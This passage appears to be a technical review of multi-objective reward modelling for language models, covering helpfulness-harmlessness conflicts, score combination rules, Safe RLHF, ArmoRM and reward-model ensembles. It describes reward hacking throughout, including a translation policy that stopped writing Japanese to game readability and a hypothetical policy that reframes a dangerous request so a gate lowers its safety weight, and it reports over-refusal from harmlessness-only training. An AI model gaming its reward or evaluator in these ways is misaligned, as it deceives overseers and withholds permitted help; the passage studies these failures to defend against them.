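| Test | Helpful model (%) | Harmless model (%) | Mixed model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that call for refusal (XSTest) | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Safe requests that sound harmful (XSTest) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Dangerous requests that call for refusal | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Clearly better against clearly worse answers (AlpacaEval Easy) | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
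| Wrong answers to a similar question (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

The single-objective models seem to have learned blanket rules about refusals. The harmless model scores a refusal above almost any other response, and the helpful model scores it below almost any answer. Each averages about 52% across the two XSTest rows, close to guessing, while the mixed model averages 75%, so only the mixed model has learned much about when to refuse.

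This affects how to read the paper's main measure, behavioural retention. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model gets right, retention is the share that the mixed model also gets right. It averaged 62% on safety tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. But when one model always refuses and the other always answers, one of them is right on nearly every item, so retention compares the mixed model with a hypothetical system that always picks the right one. The next section covers the weights and gates meant to build such a system.

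Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes models more robust to answers that only look helpful, as in the LLMBar row. But the harmless model usually picks the worse answer in the AlpacaEval row, so it may instead favour plainer or less complete responses, a preference that scores well on tests where the more attractive answer is wrong.

### Tracing the conflict to neurons

To find where the conflict arises inside the models, Tanwar and Atanasova examined neurons, the individual units in a network's feed-forward layers. For each single-objective model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data, then ablated them by setting their activations to zero.

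Ablation lowered the harmless model's accuracy on safety tests by about 12 points and the helpful model's accuracy on helpfulness tests by about 7. It also raised the helpful model's accuracy on safety tests by about 5 points. The paper concludes that the neurons support one objective and inhibit the other. A simpler explanation is that ablation weakened the models' existing tendencies and made their choices more random. The harmless model's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71% on requests it should refuse and rose from 5.8% to 33% on safe requests, so both results moved towards 50%. The models' scores also moved closer to zero, which fits this explanation.

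The neurons selected from the helpful and harmless models overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer overlapped by 30%. Some of the difference may predate reward training, because models of the same size started from the same pretrained weights, and neurons that were already highly active could appear in both sets.

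The more informative tests used the mixed model:

| Neurons ablated in the mixed model | Change on safety tests (points) | Change on helpfulness tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly matter most, but this doesn't show that the objectives conflict there. To test for conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova copied activations from each single-objective model into the mixed one. They scored a test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. For the shared neurons, the average score was −0.50 on safety tests and −0.04 on helpfulness tests. For random neurons, it was +0.38 on safety tests. The evidence that the objectives conflict in the shared neurons therefore comes almost entirely from safety tests.

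The study didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show whether the mixed models would produce worse ones. It also didn't test several heads on one trained backbone. If the objectives compete for the same neurons, separate heads would remove the contradiction in the final score but could leave the conflict in the backbone.

### Joint training with comparisons and ratings

Sharing a backbone can also help. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025, ICLR 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained one backbone jointly with two kinds of head. One head learns overall preference from comparisons, and the others learn the five HelpSteer2 attributes from ratings. The total loss is the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss and the squared error, and the two datasets don't have to contain the same responses.

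Each kind of label is meant to make up for a weakness in the other. Comparisons are plentiful, so they teach the backbone to separate good responses from bad ones, which a rating head trained on 20,000 examples may not learn well. Ratings are scarce but more detailed, so they push the backbone to represent correctness or coherence even when a cruder feature, such as length, would explain most comparisons.

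Both kinds of head improved on RewardBench:

| Backbone, trained on 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | Preference head alone (%) | Preference head, joint (%) | Rating heads alone (%) | Rating heads, joint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The jointly trained models used both datasets, while each model in the "alone" columns used only one, so some of the gain may come from more data. The paper also stresses that its 7B model beat a 70B model trained on HelpSteer2, but the margin was only 0.2 points.

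The reward hacking tests are better controlled. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork's 80,000 comparison pairs, then optimised policies on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. They used only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appeared in the Skywork data, so the HelpSteer2 ratings added labels but no new responses. The gold reward model was a 7B model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

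With a 2B backbone, averaging the scores of separately trained preference and rating models raised the gold score steadily during PPO, but did worse in best-of-n than the preference model alone. The jointly trained model's gold score rose in both tests and beat every alternative, including ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length. ODIN's gold score fell during PPO, which suggests that removing one known bias leaves others for the policy to exploit.

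The joint model did about as well using only the preference head as it did averaging all the heads. The ratings had evidently improved the shared features, so the developer could ignore the rating heads after training and still benefit.

With a 7B backbone, the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, though the joint model still led to higher gold scores. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they exposed reward model errors more than typical training would. On familiar prompts, GPT-4o preferred the joint model's policy to the ordinary model's policy in 76% of comparisons, but GPT-4o and the gold model are both only stand-ins for human judges.

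Zhang, Liu and colleagues support their results with a theorem about the average of the K rating heads:

(1/K) · Σ r_k ≥ c · r_s − ε

Here r_s is the preference head's score, and c and ε are constants. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a preference score of 4 guarantees an average attribute score of at least 1, and a score of 6 guarantees at least 2. The theorem does not require ε to be small, and if ε were 10, neither score would guarantee anything useful. The guarantee applies to the predicted attribute scores, which may be wrong.

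The theorem assumes that preference and the attributes taken together are positively correlated. This is reasonable for HelpSteer2, where people usually prefer correct and coherent answers. It is much less safe for helpfulness and harmlessness, where one label can favour answering a request and the other refusing it. This difference may explain why a shared backbone helped here while mixed training hurt in the study by Tanwar and Atanasova, though the two projects also used different backbones and kinds of labels.

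### Heads that differ mostly in name

Joint training works because ratings for the different objectives are positively correlated, but this correlation also makes the heads less distinct. A wrong answer is usually unhelpful, so ratings for correctness and helpfulness tend to rise and fall together. Annotators may strengthen the correlation if a good first impression leads them to rate a response highly on every objective.

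Suppose helpfulness and correctness ratings each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between them then has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If random annotator error contributes 0.08 to the variance of each rating, it accounts for 0.16 of that 0.2. Four fifths of the variance in the difference is then noise, and two heads trained on these ratings will learn almost the same thing.

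Adding more heads whose scores are highly correlated helps little. If five scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, their average has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.9) / 5 = 0.92, so it behaves almost like a single score. A flaw in what the heads share will also affect all five scores.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of their 19 objectives were highly correlated with verbosity. Training a policy on the sum of such heads would reward length repeatedly, including through heads labelled helpfulness and honesty. To remove the correlation, the researchers subtracted part of the verbosity score from each of the other scores. The next section covers such methods of combining scores.

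A head can also learn less than its name suggests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took a model trained only on HelpSteer2 ratings and tested it on RM-Bench pairs whose responses share a style but differ in key information. The correctness head gave the better and worse responses the same score on average. After joint training with 40,000 comparisons, the average difference rose from 0.00 to 0.43 in normalised units. A developer can check for this problem using pairs in which each response is better on a different attribute, such as a polite wrong answer and a blunt correct one, and testing whether each head gives the right response the higher score.

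### Diagnosis, priorities and weak heads

If the heads are distinct enough, they can show what a policy is learning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tracked scores for the five attributes while training a policy against an ordinary preference model. Complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. A developer who saw this pattern could stop the run before the policy became much worse. When the policy was trained against the jointly trained preference head, all five scores rose. This result is weaker evidence because the attribute heads shared a backbone with the reward head, and the policy may have exploited errors common to both.

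Separate heads also let a developer change priorities without collecting new labels. A company building an assistant for both hospital staff and schoolchildren could give harmlessness more weight in the children's version. It would still have to retrain the policy, but not the reward model.

The main drawback is the labeling work. Giving five careful ratings takes longer than choosing between two responses, so the datasets are smaller. HelpSteer2 has 20,000 examples, compared with the 26 million pairs used for the Skywork models. Ratings by language models are cheaper, but they gave worse results in the joint-training paper's test with the Gemma 2B backbone. Rating heads trained on 240,000 GPT ratings scored 50.6% on RewardBench, compared with 55.8% for heads trained on HelpSteer2.

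A poorly trained head can also damage the total reward. Picking responses with high totals favors those that the heads have overrated. If the heads' errors are independent and normally distributed, each head's average share of this overrating equals its share of the total error variance. For example, if the total is the sum of a helpfulness score with an error variance of 0.1 and an honesty score with an error variance of 0.4, the honesty head accounts for 80% of the overrating on average. Good labels are hardest to get for honesty, so adding an honesty head may give the policy the errors that are easiest to exploit.

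## Combining several objectives into one reward

Separate heads give each response several scores, but PPO and GRPO need one reward. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the policy samples two responses. A refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, while a risky answer scores 0.9 and 0.2. The rule that combines the scores and the scale of each score determine which response the policy learns to write.

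### Putting the scores on one scale

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, but the weights mean little until the developer has fixed the scale of each score. With equal weights, the risky answer gets 0.55 and the refusal gets 0.50. If the developer switches to a harmlessness head that ranks every response the same way but outputs numbers twice as large, the totals become 0.65 for the risky answer and 0.95 for the refusal, so the refusal wins even though the weights haven't changed.

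When GRPO is trained on a sum of rewards, each reward's influence depends on how much its score varies among responses to the same prompt. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara et al., 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy therefore learns almost entirely from the second reward. GRPO's own standardisation doesn't correct this, because it rescales the rewards only after they have been added together.

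Their remedy is to standardise each reward within the group first and then add the results. Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with one reward for accuracy and one for readability, and GPT-4o-mini compared the translations with those of the untrained model:

| Model and training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against untrained model (%) |
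|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, plain sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, standardised first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, plain sum | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, standardised first | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8 |

With the plain sum, the Llama policy avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one translation, it produced a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. Standardising the rewards prevented this. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because the judge strongly preferred the trained model, even though neither reward changed by more than 0.01.

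Standardising within each group can also create the illusory advantages described earlier. If eight answers to a question about baking bread have harmlessness scores between 0.970 and 0.974, standardising makes those differences count as much as the differences in helpfulness. A developer can avoid this by dividing each score by a standard deviation measured once over a broad set of prompts.

### Weights, products and floors

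Once the scales are comparable, the weights determine how large a gain on one objective offsets a loss on another. With weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, a loss of 0.1 in harmlessness cancels a gain of 0.4 in helpfulness. The refusal then gets 0.74 and the risky answer 0.34. The refusal wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is below 0.467, so equal weights narrowly favor the risky answer.

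When the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can increase it by giving up a little harmlessness for a large gain in something easier to improve. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for helpfulness, 0.5 for harmlessness and 0.3 for style. A response that loses 0.1 in harmlessness and gains 0.4 in style raises the total reward by 0.07. The scores from scalar heads have no upper limit, so a high enough style score could outweigh any amount of harm.

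A floor rules out such trades when a score falls below a chosen level. If the developer rejects every response with a harmlessness score under 0.5, the risky answer fails however helpful it is. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists safety floors of this kind alongside strict priority orders and products of scores, in which one very low score makes the combined score low.

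These rules can select responses that no weighted sum would. For example, a third response that explains the risks but leaves out the dangerous steps might score 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.55 for harmlessness. Under a weighted sum, it beats the refusal only if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5, and beats the risky answer only if that weight is below 0.44, so no weighted sum selects it. Multiplying the two scores does select it, with 0.25 against 0.18 for the risky answer and 0.09 for the refusal. The floor also selects it, because it is the more helpful of the two responses that pass.

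A floor gives no reward for harmlessness above it, so training can push the policy toward responses that only just pass. Some of these will pass only because the head scores them too high. If the head's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a response whose true harmlessness is 0.45 passes a floor of 0.5 about 31% of the time. Raising the floor to 0.65 cuts this to about 2%, but usually rejects the partial answer too.

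A floor also needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which a head trained only on comparisons does not provide. Ratings or "safe" and "unsafe" labels can give the scores a fixed reference point.

### ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights

Harmlessness should count for more in a question about explosives than in one about algebra. ArmoRM, the 19-head reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built in 2024, therefore weights its objectives according to the prompt. They froze the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and fitted the rating heads described in the previous section.

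Next they removed the correlation with length by subtracting part of the verbosity score from each of the others:

r′_k = r_k − λ_k · r_verbosity

The correction subtracts λ_k times the verbosity score from the score for objective k, with λ_k chosen so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If the original score is linear in verbosity, λ_k is the slope. For example, if the helpfulness score rises by 0.6 for each point of verbosity, a response with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for verbosity gets a corrected helpfulness score of 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The correction removes the correlation only for responses like those in UltraFeedback, and a policy may drift towards text where the relationship is different.

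The last part is the gate, a small network with three hidden layers. It reads the backbone's hidden state at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to one. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on ten sets of pairwise comparisons, with the backbone and heads still frozen, using the loss

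L = −log σ(β · (R_chosen − R_rejected))

The model learns the weights for each prompt from people's choices between responses, so nobody has to specify them. If people usually chose the safer response to dangerous prompts, training raises the weight on safety for prompts of that kind. The factor β, which is also learned and starts at 100, scales up the difference between two responses' rewards. The heads learned from ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, so this difference will rarely exceed 1, and without β the predicted probability that a person prefers either response would rarely exceed 73%.

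On the original RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. It improved most over the Bradley-Terry model on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and hard chat questions (76.8 against 65.1), and did slightly worse on ordinary chat. ArmoRM adds the ratings, the length correction and the gate together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

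A plain scalar head trained on better data has since beaten this result. The Skywork team trained it on 26 million pairs, and it scores 93.7 with an 8B backbone. ArmoRM averages 90.8 even when the benchmark's fifth category is left out. That category has half the weight of the others, and ArmoRM did worst on it. More recent work has applied the idea of a learned gate to the policy itself, as described below.

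The gate's only input is the prompt, so a policy cannot change the weights through a single response. In a conversation, however, the prompt includes the policy's earlier turns. A policy trained on whole conversations could learn to describe a dangerous request as a chemistry exercise in its first reply, so that the gate gives safety less weight in the second. If that lowered the safety weight from 0.8 to 0.4 and raised the other weight from 0.2 to 0.6, the risky answer would score 0.62 and the refusal 0.42. A developer can test for this by keeping the final request fixed, varying the earlier turns and measuring how much the weights change.

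### Llama 2's switching rule

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. Meta then reversed the sigmoid that had mapped the scores to between 0 and 1, and standardised the result to balance it properly against the KL penalty.

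On the team's safety test set, 89% of the responses under the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The other 45% were scored on harmlessness only if their prompts were tagged. If the scores in the opening example are on the same scale, the risky answer's harmlessness of 0.2 is above the threshold, so on an untagged prompt it gets its helpfulness score of 0.9 and beats the refusal's 0.1. On a tagged prompt, both answers get their harmlessness scores, and the refusal wins 0.9 to 0.2.

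The threshold also makes the reward jump abruptly. On an untagged prompt, raising the safety score of a very helpful answer from 0.14 to 0.16 raises its reward from 0.14 to 0.9, or by about 4 points once the sigmoid is undone. This creates a strong incentive to make an answer look slightly safer. The rule can also give an unsafe answer more reward than a safe one, because below the threshold it replaces the helpfulness score with the safety score instead of subtracting a penalty. For example, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets more reward than a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1.

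On tagged prompts, helpfulness does not affect the reward. A curt refusal with a safety score of 0.90 therefore earns a higher reward than a careful, useful answer with a score of 0.88, which can push the policy to refuse too often.

The team tested the effect of safety data by adding up to 100,000 safety examples to a fixed set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples. Average safety scores rose sharply and average helpfulness scores stayed level, though both came from the team's own reward models. Wrongful refusals became more common, but remained rare on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%. They were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". In these tests, the team did not compare the switching rule with another way of combining the scores.

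### Safe RLHF's moving weight

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, let the weight on harmlessness change during training. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, with higher costs for more harmful responses. Crowdworkers ranked responses by harmfulness and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. The cost model's loss uses both kinds of label:

L = −log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁ · c₁) − log σ(s₂ · c₂)

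In this loss, c₁ is the cost of the more harmful response, c₂ is the cost of the other, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so zero can serve as the threshold between them. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

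The policy then maximises the average reward on the condition that the average cost plus a constant d is at most zero. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single objective with a multiplier λ:

maximise E[r] − λ · (E[c] + d)

After each policy update, training adjusts λ as well:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. In their second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues set d to 3, which required an average cost of −3 or lower, and set the step size α to 0.04. Suppose λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit. The first update raises λ to 1.08 and the second raises it to 1.18. If the average cost then drops to −4, the next update lowers λ to 1.13.

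The policy update also divides by 1 + λ, so the weights are 1/(1 + λ) on reward and λ/(1 + λ) on cost. They are equal when λ is 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 when λ is 4. If cost is harmlessness with the sign reversed, the refusal in the opening example scores higher than the risky answer once λ exceeds 1.14.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Each round used new labels, and from the second round the researchers added prompts written to draw harmful responses from the latest model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the moving weight alone.

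A separate test compared the moving weight with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting policies worse than the Safe RLHF policy. In theory, if the policy is flexible enough and the objective includes a KL penalty, training with λ fixed at its final value should reach the same optimum. The advantage may therefore come from the path training takes, or from settling on a good weight between the seven tested. In practice, the method lets the developer choose a limit on cost without having to search for the weight that achieves it.

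The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it while still producing some harmful responses. If 90% of responses have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −3.1, which meets the limit of −3 although one response in ten is clearly harmful. Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the cost of every response, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter version. The cost model also classified only about 85% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe in the last two rounds, so a policy could learn to produce the many harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as low-cost.

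Later methods change the constraint or how they enforce it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method, LARA, keeps the model's weights frozen and trades off reward against cost during text generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the original update and applies it to models that also process images.

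### Changing the trade-off after training

With most of these rules, a developer who wants a different balance has to train the policy again. The Rewarded Soups method avoids this by training one policy for each objective from the same starting model and averaging their weights. A developer who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness adds 0.7 times the first policy's weights to 0.3 times the second's. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original.

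The merged model doesn't necessarily balance the objectives in the proportions set by the merging weights. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) found that using the desired priorities directly as merging weights lost up to 24.7% of the attainable score on a summarisation task. The best merging weights also differed between safe and risky prompts, which is much the same reason ArmoRM has a gate.

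An alternative is to keep the specialised policies as separate experts inside one model. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts with existing single-objective models and compresses each one's difference from the base model into a small LoRA adapter. It also merges these differences into adapters for particular mixtures, such as equal weights on two objectives. Small trained routers then set how much each adapter contributes for a given input. For priorities that fall between two experts, the system blends them. For example, to weight helpfulness at 0.6 and another objective at 0.4, it combines 80% of the equal-weight expert with 20% of the pure helpfulness expert.

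Li and colleagues tested seven pairs of objectives. Their system beat Rewarded Soups in every case and beat Rewards-in-Context, which states the desired reward levels in the prompt, in five of the seven. With the five HelpSteer attributes weighted equally, it averaged 62.1, compared with 61.1 for Rewards-in-Context and 58.2 for Rewarded Soups. Its lead over Rewards-in-Context came entirely from the complexity and verbosity scores. Rewards-in-Context was very slightly ahead on helpfulness, correctness and coherence together, so users might not notice an improvement.

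Training the routers also required a rule for combining rewards. A weighted sum often pushed the policy towards one extreme. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which improves whichever objective falls furthest short of a target, kept training stable. With a target of 1 for both scores in the earlier example, the largest shortfall is 0.9 for the refusal, 0.8 for the risky answer and 0.55 for the partial answer. The rule therefore picks the partial answer, which no weighted sum would choose.

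Kong and colleagues also combine LoRA experts, but their gate sets new weights at every layer, based on that layer's hidden states. They train the gate by evolutionary search instead of gradient descent. They keep a population of 20 or 40 gates, create new ones by mixing and randomly changing existing ones, and retain those that most extend the range of trade-offs the population covers. A developer then picks the gate that best fits the desired priorities, with no further training.

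The selected responses to one test prompt, a request for help hacking a computer network, resemble the three responses in the earlier example:

| Priority | Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Operational advice | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.545 |
| Balanced | Refusal that points to legitimate security resources | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.695 |
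| Safety only | Bare refusal | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.545 |

Here a weighted sum does select the middle response, because that response is much better than a compromise between the other two. The rule a developer needs therefore depends partly on what responses the policy can write.

Across three tasks built on Llama 2 7B, the evolved gates had the best average weighted score of the adjustable methods. On the assistant task, where the objectives were helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, training a separate policy for each set of priorities did better than the gates. Kong and colleagues attribute this gap to the frozen experts, since a gate can only recombine what they already do. Most of the competing methods were run only once. The scores also came from the same reward models that guided the search, although results from a language model judge were largely consistent with them on the safety task.

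These gates are less exposed to reward hacking than ArmoRM's, because the experts stay frozen and no policy is trained against the gate. A user's prompt can still shift the weights, and Kong and colleagues offer no guarantee for adversarial prompts. They also warn that anyone who has the experts and the set of gates can switch to a less safe setting with almost no effort.

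## Building an ensemble and combining its scores

The members of an ensemble all predict the same preference, so a difference between their scores suggests that at least one of them is wrong. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores, by contrast, can differ because they measure different things. Combining an ensemble's scores can cancel some errors, and developers can use the amount of disagreement to help identify unreliable scores. Both benefits require members that make different mistakes.

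### Where the differences come from

Repeating pretraining is the way to get different members that takes the most compute. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times to compare ensembles from five pretraining runs with ensembles from a single run. Members from different pretraining runs disagree more on unfamiliar text than members from the same run.

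Most developers start every ensemble member from the same pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the members share their data and training settings and differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scalar head and the order of the training pairs.

Resampling also gives each member different training data. Each member trains on pairs drawn at random with replacement, and a sample as large as the original dataset contains about 63% of the distinct pairs. Each member therefore learns from less data, which is why Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset.

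Five separate reward models with 8 billion parameters each take up about 80 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. LoRA adapters greatly reduce this because the members share one backbone. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. But each adapter changes the hidden states throughout the backbone, so scoring a response still takes one backbone run per member. Separate heads on a shared backbone need only one run in total, because they all use the same hidden states.

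| Source of differences | What the developer trains | What the developer stores | Backbone runs per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | K language models, then K reward models | K full models | K |
| Fine-tuning seed or resampled data | K reward models | K full models | K |
| LoRA adapters | K adapters, each with a head | One backbone, K adapters and heads | K |
| Heads on a shared backbone | K heads, with or without the backbone | One backbone, K heads | 1 |

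Linear heads on the same frozen backbone may end up too similar. Their loss is convex, so heads that see the same pairs move towards the same predictions on those pairs, whatever their starting weights. They keep their initial differences only for features that never vary in the training pairs. Developers can preserve more diversity by using small nonlinear heads, training each head on different data, or penalizing each head for moving away from its own random starting point.

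*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trained a backbone together with three linear heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and the reward model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model measured quality. With a single reward model, the gold score rose during PPO and then fell. The three-headed model largely prevented the fall and did about as well as three separate reward models. It needed one epoch of training, compared with three for each separate model.

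Ahmed and colleagues chose three ensemble members because they understood Coste and colleagues to have shown no gain from four or five. But Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gap between three and four members, and little difference between four and five.

Some evidence also counts against shared backbones. Ahmed and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to the model's errors on summarisation. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) cites a later comparison in which LoRA ensembles limited reward hacking better than linear heads did. A shared backbone is still a reasonable choice when memory is short, but the developer should check that the heads disagree more on responses they score wrongly.

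### Five rules and two responses

Suppose five members score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. Response B gets 4.0, 3.8, 4.2, −0.5 and 3.5. Write μ for the mean of a response's K scores and s² for their variance, the average of (r_k − μ)². The common aggregation rules then give:

| Rule | Reward | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | 2.00 | 3.00 | B |
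| Median | middle score | 2.00 | 3.80 | B |
| Minimum | lowest score | 1.90 | −0.50 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | μ − s | 1.94 | 1.23 | A |
| Mean minus weighted variance | μ − λ·s², with λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.44 | A |

Some papers divide by K − 1 instead of K when they compute the variance. This raises B's variance from 3.12 to 3.90 but changes none of the choices.

The right choice depends on why the fourth member scored B so low. If B contains an invented citation that only this member detected, the cautious rules avoid a bad response. If the member has merely learned to score bullet points low, those rules reject the better response.

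The mean limits the damage from one faulty member but doesn't remove it. If a policy finds a response that one of the five members overrates by 10 points, the mean rises by 2 points. The median hardly moves unless at least three members overrate the response. The minimum is the hardest to exploit, because it is too high only when every member overrates the response.

Using the minimum also means that one member's mistake can give a good response a low score. If each of five members badly underrates 5% of good responses, independently of the others, the minimum is too low for 23% of good responses. The minimum also falls as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty averages 1.87.

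In the example, the variance rule chooses A only if λ is above 0.32. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.1 in a PPO run, and here the rule would choose A at 0.5 but B at 0.1. The right value also depends on the scale of the scores, because halving every score halves the mean but divides the variance by four. With λ still at 0.5, B would then get 1.11 and A 1.00, so the choice would switch to B. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem, because the standard deviation has the same units as the mean.

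Both penalties also count unusually high scores against a response as much as unusually low ones. Suppose response C gets 2.1 from four members and 7.1 from the fifth. Every member scores C at least as high as A, but C's mean is 3.1 and its standard deviation is 2.0, so either rule gives it only 1.1 and ranks it below A. A developer might want this in case the 7.1 is an error that the policy has found, but taking the minimum guards against that error without ranking C below A.

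### Members need a common zero point

These rules require all members to share a zero point, but Bradley-Terry training leaves each member with its own arbitrary offset for each prompt.

Suppose the fourth member's offset is 5 points higher. It now scores A at 7.0 and B at 4.5, so it still prefers A by 2.5 points, and no other member has changed. The results are very different:

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
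|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 4.00 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 4.00 | B |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 3.50 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.00 | 3.66 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | 3.94 | B |

All three cautious rules have switched from A to B. The members now seem to disagree about A, although their real disagreement is about B. The mean still puts B ahead by one point, because the offset raises both averages equally. Of the five rules, only the mean always ranks responses to the same prompt the same way, whatever the offsets.

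The centring penalty from the section on scalar heads reduces the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used it for all their ensembles except those trained on labels for single responses, because those labels already fix the zero point.

A developer can also remove the offsets after training by subtracting each member's score for a baseline response to the same prompt. With A as the baseline, B gets 2.0, 1.7, 2.3, −2.5 and 1.5, with or without the extra 5 points. Members may still differ in scale, so standardising their scores is also worthwhile.

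### One formula behind several rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty can all come from one formula. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

The derivation treats the ensemble's scores as a probability distribution p, with equal weight on each member. An imagined opponent may shift the weights to a new distribution q in order to lower the average score, but pays b times the KL divergence for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

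minimum over q of Σ q_k · r_k + b · KL(q ‖ p)

At the minimum, r_k + b · log(q_k / p_k) must be the same for every member, so q_k is proportional to p_k · exp(−r_k/b). Write C for the average of exp(−r/b) under p, which makes the new weights add up to one. Then:

log(q_k / p_k) = −r_k/b − log C

Averaging this under q and multiplying by b gives the opponent's payment, −Σ q_k · r_k − b · log C. Adding the average score cancels the sum and leaves

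effective reward = −b · log E[exp(−r/b)]

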